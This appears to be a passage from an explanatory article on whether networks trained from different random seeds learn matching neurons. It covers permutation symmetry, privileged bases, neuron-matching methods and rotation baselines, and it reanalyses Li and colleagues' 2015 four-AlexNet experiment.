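# Do Neural Networks Trained from Different Random Seeds Learn the Same Neurons?

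## Neurons, random seeds and what it would mean for neurons to recur

An artificial neural network is a function made of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies it by a matrix of weights, adds a list of constants (the biases), and applies a simple nonlinear function to each result. A neuron, or unit, is one of the numbers the layer outputs. Training starts with random weights and adjusts them gradually until the network does well at some task, such as naming the object in a photograph or predicting the next word of a text.

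Because the starting weights are random, two training runs with the same design and data finish with different weights, but the resulting networks usually perform about equally well. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four copies of an image classifier from different random starting weights, and each copy classified between 58.65% and 58.84% of the validation photographs correctly. The networks might also have similar neurons, so that if one has a neuron that responds to curved edges, the other three do too. Li and colleagues use "convergent learning" to mean that independently trained networks learn similar features, either in individual neurons or in groups of neurons.

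### Layers and neurons

A layer computes h = σ(Wx + b), where x is the input, W is the weight matrix, b is the vector of biases, and σ is a nonlinearity applied to each coordinate separately. A common choice of σ is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Neuron j is the j-th coordinate of h, and its value on a given input is its activation. A convolutional network applies the same weights at every position in an image, so one channel counts as one neuron.

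Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, contain layers of this kind too. They alternate attention blocks, which move information between positions in the text, with MLP blocks (for "multilayer perceptron"), which process each position on its own. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, write the MLP block as

MLP(x) = W_out σ(W_in x + b_in) + b_out

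The neurons in this formula are the coordinates of σ(W_in x + b_in). In GPT-2, σ is GELU, a smooth variant of ReLU. Each neuron has two sets of weights. Row j of W_in determines which inputs activate neuron j, and column j of W_out determines what the neuron adds to the model's running state when it is active. GPT-2 Medium has 98,304 neurons.

### What a seed changes

A computer produces "random" numbers by a fixed procedure that starts from a number called the seed. Changing the seed changes every random choice in the training run, while the architecture, data and training settings stay the same. The most important of these choices are the initial weights and, often, the order of the training examples.

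Initial weights and data order matter about equally. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), the final loss of a 300-million-parameter language model had a standard deviation of 0.0076 when only the initial weights varied, 0.0072 when only the data order varied, and 0.0082 when both did. Two runs with the same seed can still differ slightly, because graphics processors working together may add numbers in a different order each time. *The FID Lottery* (2026), which retrained an image generator many times, attributes the variation between its runs to the random draws rather than to this arithmetic noise.

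Networks trained from different seeds can have similar average accuracy and still answer individual questions differently. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared ten seeds at each of five language-model sizes, varying both the initial weights and the make-up of the training batches. Accuracy was largely consistent across seeds, except for two outlying runs at the largest size. But seeds agreed only moderately on individual multiple-choice questions, scoring about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This leaves some room for the networks to differ internally.

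### Why neuron 7 need not match neuron 7

Comparing neuron 7 of one network with neuron 7 of another fails because the numbering of neurons within a layer is arbitrary and doesn't depend on what the networks have learned.

Let P be a permutation matrix, a matrix that reorders the coordinates of a vector. Because σ applies the same function to each coordinate, σ(Pz) = Pσ(z). If we replace a layer's weights W with PW, its biases b with Pb, and the next layer's weights V with VPᵀ, where Pᵀ undoes the reordering, then the next layer computes VPᵀPσ(Wx + b) = Vσ(Wx + b). Permutation symmetry means that we can reorder a layer's neurons in this way, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, without changing the network's function.

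In *Git Re-Basin*, Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022) credit Robert Hecht-Nielsen (1990) with the observation that the neurons in a layer can be reordered, along with their weights, without changing what the network computes. They also count the equivalent orderings. A small network with three layers of 512 neurons has about 10^3498, and ResNet50, a standard image classifier, has about 10^55109, compared with perhaps 10^82 atoms in the observable universe. Training doesn't favor any of these orderings, because the initial weights of all the neurons in a layer usually come from the same distribution. Neuron 7 and neuron 400 differ at the start only by chance, and the seed alone determines which of the equivalent orderings a run reaches. Finding a neuron's counterpart in another network therefore requires comparing neurons by behavior, for instance by checking which ones' activations rise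 and fall together over many inputs.

### Rotating a layer

Reordering shuffles a layer without harm. Whether rotation does so as well depends on the nonlinearity.

*On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (Brown, Vyas and Bansal, 2023) begins with a network that has no nonlinearity, f(x) = W₂W₁x. Multiplying its hidden layer by any rotation matrix O, and the next layer's weights by the inverse of O, gives W₂O⁻¹OW₁x, which equals W₂W₁x. The function is the same, but each hidden coordinate is now a linear combination of the old ones. There is little point in asking what coordinate 7 of such a layer represents, since it could be almost any combination without changing the function.

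With a ReLU in the layer, the trick stops working. Take the vector x = (1, −1) just before the nonlinearity. ReLU turns it into (1, 0). Now rotate x by 45 degrees counterclockwise first, which gives (√2, 0). ReLU finds nothing negative to remove and leaves this vector alone, so rotating back by 45 degrees returns (1, −1). That is not (1, 0). The negative coordinate that ReLU was supposed to wipe out has slipped through. (Had the rotation gone clockwise, the answer would have been (0, 0), which is wrong in a different way.)

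No correction in the next layer, whether the reverse rotation or anything else, can always recover the original layer's output, because ReLU can erase differences between rotated vectors that it would have kept without the rotation. For example, the same counterclockwise rotation turns (−1, 1) and (−1, −1) into (−√2, 0) and (0, −√2), and ReLU sends both to (0, 0). Without the rotation, ReLU gives (0, 1) and (0, 0), which are still distinct.

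Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, work out which linear changes to a layer's inputs to its nonlinearity σ can be undone by the next layer. An invertible matrix A qualifies if there is another invertible matrix B with σ(Ax) = Bσ(x) for every x. If σ is the identity, any invertible A qualifies. If σ is ReLU, A can only reorder neurons and rescale each one by a positive factor. For example, doubling a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights leaves the network's output unchanged. *Relative Representations* (2024) notes that GELU, the nonlinearity in GPT-2, likewise permits nothing beyond reordering and rescaling.

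Two networks can compute the same function without having the same neurons up to order and scale. In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) catalog other changes that preserve the function when a network has more neurons than it needs. For example, a neuron can be split into two copies, with its outgoing weight divided between them, or a group of neurons can be added whose effects on the output cancel. Using such changes, they construct networks that compute exactly the same function but whose hidden layers have nearly uncorrelated patterns of similarity between inputs. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether ordinary training produces matching neurons.

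### Privileged bases, polysemantic neurons and superposition

A basis is a choice of axes for a space, and a layer's neurons supply one for its activations. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls a basis privileged when part of the architecture, such as an elementwise nonlinearity, makes its axes special and so encourages features to line up with them. A feature here is, roughly, a property of the input that the network represents as a direction in activation space, though Elhage and colleagues concede that a satisfactory definition is hard to find. The hidden layer of a transformer's MLP has a privileged basis. Elhage and colleagues give the residual stream, the running vector that every layer of a transformer reads from and adds to, as an example of a space without one, since it has no elementwise nonlinearity of its own.

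They warn that features often do not align with neurons even when there is a privileged basis. A privileged basis is only a minimal condition for the question of what a neuron represents to make sense.

A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated features, whereas a monosemantic neuron responds to one. One explanation of polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by spreading them over overlapping sets of neurons. The essay *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that neurons could be polysemantic without superposition, because a network with more neurons than features could still represent those features along directions that don't align with individual neurons.

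A privileged basis sometimes makes a large difference. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for small sets of coordinates in the language model Llama 3.1 8B that would account for its choice between singular and plural verbs. The sets were about a hundred times smaller when they used the MLP's neurons than when they used the coordinates of the MLP's output, after W_out has mixed the neurons together. They hypothesize that the elementwise nonlinearity causes this difference.

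### Three possible outcomes

If two training runs differ only in their seed, comparing the same hidden layer in both has broadly three possible outcomes.

1. The same neurons, reordered. Every neuron in network A has a partner in network B that responds to the same inputs, perhaps on a different scale.
2. The same subspace, with different axes. A linear map converts A's activations into B's, so the two layers carry the same information, but individual neurons do not correspond. Where A has one neuron for horizontal edges and one for vertical edges, B might have two neurons that each respond to a different mixture of both.
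3. Different features. Some of what A represents has no counterpart in B, not even in a combination of B's neurons.

Several authors have named the distinction between reordered neurons and rotated axes. *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) contrasts a "convergent basis hypothesis" with an "arbitrary basis hypothesis". In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) call alignment strong when the coordinates of two layers match up to order and scale, and weak when the layers agree only up to a linear map plus a constant shift.

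Even tiny networks can solve the same task with different features. Theiss and colleagues trained two-neuron ReLU networks on XOR, the task of reporting whether exactly one of two inputs is on. From different random starts, the networks reached six distinct solutions in two families, and the representations in one family were nearly uncorrelated with those in the other.

A real layer can show a mix of these outcomes. Li and colleagues found nearly perfect partners for some neurons and no good partner for others in the same layer. They suggest one way this could happen. If one network uses six neurons to cover the range of human faces and another uses five, one-to-one pairing leaves one neuron without a partner even though no information is missing. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026) also finds an intermediate result in language models, whose axes are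 aligned better than under a random rotation but less well than in the best possible alignment.

### Axes that matter and axes that recur

Brown and colleagues distinguish two claims. The first is that the axes matter within a single network, because rotating a layer does damage that later layers cannot make up for. The second is that the basis is convergent, meaning that all training runs reach the same axes, up to reordering.

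A basis can be privileged without being convergent. Two networks might each depend entirely on their own axes while the axes of one sit at an angle to those of the other, much as drivers in Britain all keep left and drivers in France all keep right. The ReLU example above concerns only one network, so it doesn't show what a second run would do. Brown and colleagues conclude that the image classifiers they studied have privileged bases that are not convergent. It is hard to imagine a basis that is convergent but not privileged, because if independent runs keep landing on the same axes, something in the architecture or the training must be singling those axes out.

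This distinction limits what an experiment can establish. If rotating a layer lowers accuracy, that is not evidence that its neurons recur in other runs. A neuron with no match in another run may also still have a specific function in its own network.

### Why interpretability researchers care

Interpretability research tries to explain what a network does in terms of its internal parts. Gurnee and colleagues argue that if these parts recur, patient study of one network carries over to others, and something like a periodic table of neural circuits might be possible. If the low-level details are completely different in every model, studying one closely makes much less sense, and effort should go into automated methods. They also hypothesized that neurons found in every run are more likely to be monosemantic, and hoped to use recurrence to find them. They treat a new seed as the smallest change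 to a model, so the match between seeds gives a rough upper bound on the match after larger changes, such as a new architecture or new data.

For some years, polysemantic neurons led many researchers to stop studying neurons and train separate tools to extract features. Recent work has partly revived interest in neurons. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) examined transcoders, which are sparse replacements trained to imitate an MLP layer, and found that in late layers around half of the active features closely copy single neurons. These copies were also the features most likely to reappear when a transcoder was trained from another seed. The underlying language model stayed the same, so this result shows stability in the transcoders and leaves open whether the model's own neurons would recur if the model were trained from another seed.

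Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, identified six neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that promote words beginning with a vowel after the article "an". The six layers involved hold 86,016 neurons. Keeping only those six, plus four general-purpose neurons that rank among the most influential on more than a fifth of all prompts, largely preserved the model's predictions after "an", while removing the six disrupted most of them. The six neurons hardly seem arbitrary, but Llama-3.1-8B is a single trained model, and only a second training run from a new seed could show whether they have counterparts.

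## How neurons in two networks are matched

To match the neurons of two networks, A and B, researchers run both on the same inputs, score how similar each neuron of A is to each neuron of B, and choose partners from the scores. The same table of scores can give an average match of 0.875 or 0.55, depending on the rule for choosing partners.

### Recording activations

The recording step produces a list of numbers for each neuron, consisting of its activations on every input. Uriot and Izzo (2020), in *Safe Crossover of Neural Networks Through Neuron Alignment*, call this list the neuron's activation vector. In a fully connected layer, where every neuron receives input from the whole previous layer, each image contributes one number per neuron. In a convolutional layer, each image contributes one number per neuron for every position in the image. In a language model, each token (a word or piece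 of a word) contributes one number per neuron. Gurnee and colleagues used 100 million tokens from the Pile, a large collection of text.

Networks that differ only in their seed split text into the same tokens, so their neurons' activations can be compared token by token. Different families of language models may split text differently, so Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, cut the text only where both models have a token boundary, then average each neuron's activations over the tokens in each piece.

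### Correlation and its alternatives

The usual similarity score is the Pearson correlation. For neuron i of A, with activation x_i, and neuron j of B, with activation y_j, it is

ρ_ij = E[(x_i − μ_i)(y_j − μ_j)] / (σ_i σ_j)

where E is the average over all inputs, and μ and σ are each neuron's mean and standard deviation. The correlation is 1 when the two activations rise and fall in exact proportion, 0 when they have no linear relationship, and −1 when one falls exactly as the other rises. Computing it for every pair gives a table with a row for each neuron of A and a column for each neuron of B. For two copies of GPT-2 Medium, the full table has about 9.7 billion entries.

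Correlation does not change when a neuron's activations are rescaled by a positive constant or shifted by a constant. For example, if y_j = 3x_i + 2 on every input, then ρ_ij = 1. This makes correlation suitable for matching neurons, because the next layer can undo both changes through its weights and biases.

Correlation can miss relationships that don't follow a straight line. Suppose one neuron's activation is 0, 1 or 2 equally often, and another's is 1 whenever the first is at 0 or 2, and 0 whenever the first is at 1. The first neuron completely determines the second, but their correlation is 0. Mutual information catches such cases. It measures how much knowing one activation tells us about the other:

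I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) log[ p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) ]

Here p(x, y) is how often the two values occur together, and p(x) and p(y) are how often each occurs overall. If the neurons are independent, every logarithm is 0, so the sum is 0.

Li and colleagues mostly matched neurons by correlation, which is faster to compute than mutual information. To check whether the choice of score affected their matches, they also estimated mutual information from 60,000 activation samples, sorting each neuron's values into bins that each held 5% of them, with a separate bin for values at or near zero. In the first convolutional layer, seven of the eight best-matched pairs were the same with both scores. Mutual information is also arguably too permissive, since it gives a high score to two neurons that respond to opposite things.

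Matching neurons by their weights requires no data, but *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks* (Kutomanov, 2026) argues that comparing weights directly is unreliable because ReLU neurons can be rescaled and reordered without changing the network's output. Normalizing each neuron's weights to a standard length removes differences in scale. Order is harder to handle because a neuron's incoming weights follow the order of the previous layer's neurons, which also need matching. Methods for merging networks have ways to work around this.

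Kutomanov instead compares the sets of inputs on which neurons are active. The distance between two neurons is the Jaccard distance, which is the number of inputs that activate exactly one of them divided by the number that activate at least one. This measure ignores how strongly each neuron responds.

### Neurons that never fire

The correlation is undefined for a neuron whose activation never changes, because its standard deviation is 0 and the formula gives 0 divided by 0. The typical case is a dead ReLU neuron, which outputs 0 on every input.

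The treatment of dead neurons can change the average correlation. Suppose 20 of a layer's 100 neurons are dead, and the other 80 have an average correlation of 0.6 with their partners. Leaving out the dead neurons gives an average of 0.6, while counting them as zeros gives 0.48. In *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025) had to deal with dead units in sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks meant to separate a network's features. They split their test data into five parts and deleted every unit that was silent throughout at least one part. Kutomanov's procedure identifies dead neurons in a separate step. It does the same for neurons that are active on every input, which look identical to one another if we record only when they fire.

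Correlation is also unreliable for nearly dead neurons. If two neurons each fire on only one input in a sample of a million, their correlation is exactly 1 when the input is the same and about 0 when it is different. Either result depends on just one or two inputs, so it is weak evidence of whether the neurons match.

### Choosing partners

Suppose A and B have two neurons each, with these correlations:

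| | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| A2 | 0.85 | 0.20 |

Semi-matching pairs each neuron of A with its most similar neuron in B and allows repeats. A1 and A2 both pair with B1, for an average of (0.90 + 0.85)/2 = 0.875, and B2 is unmatched. Starting from B gives a different result, because B1 and B2 both pair with A1 and the average is 0.85.

One-to-one matching uses each neuron only once and picks the pairing with the highest total correlation. Pairing A1 with B1 leaves A2 with B2, for an average of (0.90 + 0.20)/2 = 0.55. Pairing A1 with B2 and A2 with B1 gives the best possible average, (0.80 + 0.85)/2 = 0.825. A greedy method, which takes the highest correlation first and then repeats with the remaining neurons, would pair A1 with B1 and end up with 0.55.

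Semi-matching never gives a lower average than one-to-one matching, because it maximizes the same sum with fewer constraints. It is suited to testing whether a given neuron of A has a counterpart anywhere in B, while one-to-one matching is suited to testing whether B's layer is A's layer in a different order. Uriot and Izzo also point out that rearranging B by a one-to-one matching leaves B's function unchanged, whereas semi-matching may copy some neurons and drop others. However, one-to-one matching can give a leftover neuron, like the sixth face neuron in the earlier example, an almost unrelated partner.

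Finding the best one-to-one pairing is called the assignment problem. A layer has far too many possible pairings to try them all, but the Hungarian algorithm, which Kutomanov uses, finds the best one in a number of steps that grows roughly with the cube of the number of neurons. Uriot and Izzo note that computing the correlations and solving the assignment problem together take very little computation compared with training the networks.

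One-to-one matching can't give every neuron a partner when one layer is wider than the other. Soft matching gets around this by letting a neuron divide its weight among several partners. *Soft Matching Distance* explains the idea as a shipping problem. Each of A's N_A neurons is a warehouse with 1/N_A of the goods, each of B's N_B neurons is a warehouse that must receive 1/N_B, and P_ij is the amount that goes from i to j. If every unit of goods sent from i to j earns ρ_ij, the soft-matching score is the most that any shipping plan can earn:

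s(A, B) = max over P of Σ_ij P_ij ρ_ij

subject to P_ij ≥ 0, Σ_j P_ij = 1/N_A for every i, and Σ_i P_ij = 1/N_B for every j.

When the layers have the same width, splitting a neuron's shipment among several neurons can't score higher than the best one-to-one pairing, so the score is the average correlation under that pairing (0.825 in the example). This follows from a theorem of Birkhoff and von Neumann. When the widths differ, some splitting is unavoidable. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) finds the best plan with the network simplex algorithm, a standard method for such problems.

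*Soft Matching Distance* also shows how semi-matching inflates the scores of wide layers. Suppose A has three neurons, B has three others that are uncorrelated with A's, and a third network, C, has a copy of all six. Semi-matching gives a perfect 1 both from A to C and from B to C, even though A and B are unrelated. Soft matching gives 0.5 in both cases. Each neuron of A has a weight of 1/3 but can assign only 1/6 to its copy, so the other half of its weight must go to neurons uncorrelated with it.

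Dravid and colleagues use another rule, mutual nearest neighbors, which keeps a pair only if each neuron is the other's best match. They call the neurons in these pairs Rosetta Neurons. In the two-by-two example, the rule keeps A1 with B1 and leaves A2 and B2 unmatched. The rule sets no minimum correlation, so two weakly correlated neurons can be paired if neither has a better match. In a large square table of independent random numbers, the rule would match about half of the rows to a column by chance.

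### The rotation baseline

A best correlation of 0.4 may arise by chance rather than from a partial match. If activations were independent noise and we had only 100 inputs, the best of 98,304 candidates would typically have a correlation of about 0.4 with any given neuron.

With 100 million independent inputs, the same calculation gives about 0.0004, so sampling luck is a smaller concern in the GPT-2 studies than the fact that both networks process the same text. Their activations may vary with many of the same things, such as how common a word is or where it appears in a passage. Even an arbitrary direction in B's activation space can then correlate somewhat with a neuron of A, and the best of thousands of directions may correlate quite well.

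Gurnee and colleagues therefore repeat the search after replacing the neurons in each layer of network B with random mixtures of them. If V is the matrix of a layer's activations, with one row per neuron, the mixtures are the rows of RV, where R is a random matrix. They span the same space as the original neurons but lie along arbitrary axes. If a neuron in network A correlates as well with the mixtures as with B's real neurons, there is no evidence that B's axes are special for that neuron.

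The excess correlation of neuron i is the difference between the two results, averaged over the set M of other networks:

excess_i = (1/|M|) Σ_m ( max_j ρ_ij^m − max_j ρ̄_ij^m )

Here ρ_ij^m is the correlation with neuron j of network m, and ρ̄_ij^m is the correlation with mixture j. The two maxima run over the whole network, so a neuron's best partner may be in a different layer. Li and colleagues, by contrast, compared only neurons in the same layer.

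Gurnee and colleagues count a neuron as universal if its excess correlation is above 0.5. For example, a hypothetical neuron might have best correlations of 0.82, 0.78, 0.85 and 0.75 with four other networks, and 0.25, 0.22, 0.28 and 0.25 with their rotated versions. The averages are 0.80 and 0.25, so its excess correlation is the difference, 0.55, and it qualifies. A second neuron that averages 0.90 with real neurons and 0.45 with rotated ones does not qualify, because its excess is only 0.45, even though its counterparts resemble it more closely. A neuron with an average baseline of 0.5 or more can never qualify, because no correlation exceeds 1.

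Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that no threshold is principled, and the choice greatly affects how many neurons count as universal. In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) found that 11.33% of neurons in GPT-2 Small passed a threshold of 0.4, 5.71% passed 0.5 and 2.41% passed 0.6, at the latest of the three points in training that they examined. They also applied the threshold to each pair of networks separately instead of averaging over four, so by their definition a neuron can be universal relative to one network but not another.

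Both studies use a random Gaussian matrix for R, with entries drawn independently from a normal distribution. Such a matrix is not strictly a rotation, because a rotation preserves all lengths and angles. In a layer as wide as GPT-2 Medium's, which has 4,096 neurons, any two rows of R are usually almost perpendicular, but R still stretches some directions and nearly flattens others. This probably matters little for the baseline, because each row points in a uniformly random direction, as it would in a true random rotation, and correlation ignores the row's length. *Soft Matching Distance* uses true rotations in experiments that gradually turn a layer away from its original axes.

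### Untrained networks and shuffled data

Dravid and colleagues used two other baselines. For the first, they ran their matching procedure on untrained networks, with three random seeds. It produced few matches, and the number did not grow systematically with network size. The architecture and the number of candidates therefore can't explain why larger trained networks had more matches.

They then kept the trained networks but shuffled how the inputs were paired, so that the procedure compared A's activation on one input with B's activation on another. This preserves each neuron's range of activations and removes only the correspondence between the networks. The growth with size disappeared again, so it must have depended on neurons responding to the same inputs, not just on how often or how strongly they fire.

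Only the rotation baseline tests whether the axes match. If two networks learned the same subspace with different axes, their neurons would still correlate, and those correlations could easily exceed the ones from both untrained networks and shuffled data. But the rotation baseline doesn't show that training produced the match, so it complements the other two.

Rotation is also likely to raise the excess correlation of rarely active neurons. Many neurons are near zero most of the time and occasionally large, while the activations of a mixture of thousands of neurons tend to be spread more like a bell curve. Random mixtures are therefore likely to match a rarely active neuron poorly, which would lower its baseline.

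### Measures that ignore the axes

Several popular ways of comparing networks can't tell us whether individual neurons match, because rotating a layer leaves their scores unchanged or nearly so.

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds a weighted sum of A's neurons and a weighted sum of B's neurons that correlate as highly as possible. It then finds further pairs of sums that are uncorrelated with the earlier ones. Suppose one of B's sums is sᵀy, where y is the vector of B's activations and s the weights. If we rotate the layer by a rotation matrix Q, y becomes Qy, and the new weights Qs give the same sum, (Qs)ᵀQy = sᵀy, so the correlations don't change. In *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018) note that the correlations also stay the same under any invertible linear map plus a constant shift. They consider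 this an advantage because it lets them compare networks without matching neurons first.

The CCA weights, unlike the correlations, depend on the axes. Uriot and Izzo use these weights to propose pairs of neurons, choosing those with the largest weights in each network. They warn that CCA can pick up chance correlations, especially in wide layers.

Linear regression predicts each neuron in network B from a weighted sum of all the neurons in network A. Rotating A does not change the predictions, because the regression weights can compensate. Rotating B leaves the total squared error the same, but the average of the per-neuron scores can change somewhat.

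Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares the two networks' patterns of similarity between inputs. If X holds a layer's activations, with one row per input, then XXᵀ contains the dot product of the activations for every pair of inputs. Linear CKA centers the activations and compares the resulting matrices from the two networks. Rotating a layer turns X into XQ, but XQ(XQ)ᵀ = XQQᵀXᵀ = XXᵀ, so the rotation doesn't change linear CKA.

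In the earlier example of edge neurons, suppose A's two neurons, h (horizontal) and v (vertical), are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and B's neurons compute (h + v)/√2 and (h − v)/√2. CCA, CKA and linear regression all give the maximum score of 1, but the best one-to-one matching has an average correlation of only 0.71. The gap widens when each neuron of B mixes more neurons of A. With an equal mixture of 100 uncorrelated neurons, no single correlation exceeds 0.1, but the other three scores can still be 1.

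*Soft Matching Distance* gives an example from AlexNet, an image classifier whose first layer has 64 filters, many of which detect edges. After a random rotation of the layer, hardly any of the filters look like edge detectors, but CCA and CKA still treat the original and rotated layers as equivalent.

Procrustes distance shows how the two kinds of measure differ. If X and Y are the activation matrices of two layers of equal width, centered and scaled to the same overall size, the distance is the smallest value of ‖X − YQ‖ over all rotations and reflections Q. If Q must be a permutation, this becomes a one-to-one matching distance. Two layers that are close under rotation but far apart under permutation have a similar geometry along different axes.

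## The 2015 experiment with four image classifiers

Yixuan Li, Jason Yosinski, Jeff Clune, Hod Lipson and John Hopcroft presented an early version of their experiment at a workshop in 2015. They described the experiment as a first attempt to find out whether separately trained networks learn the same features. Later studies have adopted their term "convergent learning" and their method of pairing neurons.

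### Networks and recordings

The four networks closely followed AlexNet, which has five convolutional layers (conv1 to conv5) and three fully connected ones. In the original, some layers received input from only half of the previous layer's channels so that the network could run on two graphics processors. Li and colleagues removed this restriction so that any grouping of neurons they found would come from training rather than the wiring. They trained the networks on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, each from a different set of random weights. All four were slightly less accurate than the original AlexNet, which reached 59.3%.

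They then ran the ImageNet validation photographs through each network and computed correlations between neurons in the same layer. A conv1 channel covers a 55-by-55 grid of positions, so each photograph contributes 3,025 values per conv1 neuron. The grid in conv3 to conv5 is 13 by 13, which gives 169 values per neuron.

### How many neurons had a partner

In the first network, Net1, 17% of the conv1 neurons and 92% of the conv4 neurons had no partner in the second network, Net2, with a correlation above 0.5. The table also gives average correlations from Li and colleagues' published code for the experiment.

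| Layer | Neurons | No partner above 0.5 | Average correlation, semi-matching | Average correlation, one-to-one | Same partner under both rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 96 | 17% | 0.70 | 0.66 | 73% |
| conv2 | 256 | 37% | 0.56 | 0.51 | 58% |
| conv3 | 384 | 63% | 0.48 | 0.45 | 62% |
| conv4 | 384 | 92% | 0.37 | 0.34 | 58% |
| conv5 | 256 | 75% | 0.42 | 0.38 | 64% |

A correlation threshold of 0.5 is lenient, since a neuron at that level accounts for only a quarter of its partner's variance. Even so, only about 30 of conv4's 384 neurons passed it.

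Matching gets steadily worse from conv1 to conv4 and then recovers a little in conv5. Li and colleagues write that the matches are best in conv1 and conv5 and worse in between, but by their own measurements conv5 has more neurons without partners than conv2 or conv3, and lower average correlations.

How well neurons match also varies widely within a single layer. In conv1, a neuron's highest correlation with any neuron in another network ranged from nearly 1 down to about 0.3. In the best-matched pairs, the two neurons also respond most strongly to similar-looking image patches. Li and colleagues conclude that the networks share a core of features, and that only some networks learn the others.

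The match rates don't measure how rare an unmatched feature is, because they cover only Net1 and Net2. A Net1 neuron without a match in Net2 might have had one in both Net3 and Net4. It might also have had one in a neighboring layer of Net2, since the comparison was limited to neurons in the same layer.

Li and colleagues' check with mutual information is some evidence that the conv1 matches don't depend on the choice of score. But they show its results only for conv1 and conv2, where they had already found many partners using correlation. The check would be more useful in conv4, where most neurons seemed to have no partner and correlation may have missed some relationships.

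The researchers also compared how strongly neurons respond, this time across all four networks. The sorted average activations of a layer's neurons formed similar curves in each network, but similar neurons could be at very different places on the curve. In conv2, a Net1 neuron that responded to horizontal lines had an average activation of 121.8, while similar neurons in Net2 and Net4 averaged about 27, a difference in scale that correlation does not measure.

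### Why one-to-one matching does worse

Semi-matching and one-to-one matching paired most neurons with the same partner. In conv1, the two methods gave 27% of neurons different partners, and those neurons' correlations with their partners were about 0.15 lower on average under one-to-one matching.

Li and colleagues suggest that the two networks may use different numbers of neurons for the same job, as in the earlier hypothetical example of six face neurons in one network and five in the other. They also found real groups of unequal size, such as four neurons in Net1 and three in Net2 that responded to green objects. One-to-one matching leaves at least one of the four without a green partner, even though both networks represent green objects.

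Requiring one-to-one matches explains little of the poor matching in the higher layers. In conv4, letting neurons share a match raises the average correlation only from 0.34 to 0.37. Most conv4 neurons therefore have no close counterpart in Net2, even when matches can be shared.

### Predicting one neuron from several

A neuron without a close counterpart may still be a combination of several neurons in the other network. To test this, Li and colleagues trained what they call a mapping layer, which predicts each neuron of Net2 from a weighted sum of the neurons in the same layer of Net1:

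ŷ_j = Σ_i W_ji x_i

Here x_i is the activation of neuron i in Net1, ŷ_j is the predicted activation of neuron j in Net2, and W_ji is a weight. They first shifted and scaled all the activations so that every neuron counted equally. The weights W were then trained to make the following quantity small on average:

Σ_j (y_j − ŷ_j)² + λ Σ_ij |W_ji|

The first sum is the squared prediction error. The second is a penalty on the size of the weights, and λ sets its strength. This method, the LASSO, makes many weights exactly zero, because a weight stays nonzero only if it reduces the error by more than it adds to the penalty. One-to-one matching is an extreme case in which every row and column of W has a single nonzero entry.

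If the predictions remain good when a strong penalty leaves only a few weights per neuron, then a few Net1 neurons are enough to predict each Net2 neuron. For conv1, Li and colleagues chose a penalty of λ = 10^−2.6, about 0.0025, which left an average of 4.7 Net1 neurons for each predicted neuron. For conv2, they chose λ = 10^−3, which left an average of 2.5.

The average prediction errors for four of the six penalties they tried were:

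| Layer | λ = 0 | λ = 10^−4 | λ = 10^−3 | λ = 10^−1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 0.170 | 0.162 | 0.172 | 0.517 |
| conv2 | 0.372 | 0.337 | 0.392 | 0.514 |
| conv3 | 0.434 | 0.383 | 0.462 | 0.496 |
| conv4 | 0.478 | 0.423 | 0.477 | 0.488 |
| conv5 | 0.484 | 0.439 | 0.436 | 0.477 |

With the strongest penalty, the error is close to 0.5 in every layer. That is probably the error of a mapping whose weights are all zero, which predicts only each neuron's average.

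The conv1 mapping works fairly well. At the chosen penalty, it used about five neurons per prediction and had an error of 0.235, just under half the baseline of 0.5. The penalty reduced accuracy somewhat, since the error without it was 0.170. The conv2 mapping used 2.5 neurons per prediction but removed less than a quarter of the error, so it is a sparse description of only a small part of what the Net2 neurons do.

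The count of neurons also depends on which weights are large enough to include. In the published code, one Net2 neuron in conv1 has three Net1 predictors with weights of about 0.35, 0.27 and 0.008, so nearly all of the prediction comes from the first two.

### Why the mappings failed in higher layers

The mappings predicted poorly in conv3 to conv5, even without a penalty. Li and colleagues say they don't fully understand why. The networks might have learned different features in these layers, or the training procedure might have failed to find good weights.

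The error table shows that in every layer, a mapping with a penalty of 10^−4 had a lower error than one with no penalty. This suggests a problem with how the mappings were trained. A mapping without a penalty can use any weights, including those a penalized mapping finds, so its lowest possible error on the data it fits can't be higher. Overfitting could produce the same pattern on new photographs, but it seems unlikely here because each predicted neuron has at most 384 weights and every photograph supplies at least 169 positions to fit them to.

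The correlations in the first table also suggest that the mapping without a penalty had a higher error than it could have reached. Predicting a neuron from one partner with correlation ρ removes a fraction ρ² of the squared error. In conv5 the average best correlation is 0.42, so predicting each neuron from its best partner alone would remove at least 17% of the error on average, lowering it from 0.5 to about 0.41 or less. The mapping could use that partner and the 255 other neurons, but its error was 0.484. The same calculation for conv2, conv3 and conv4 also gives a lower error than the mapping achieved.

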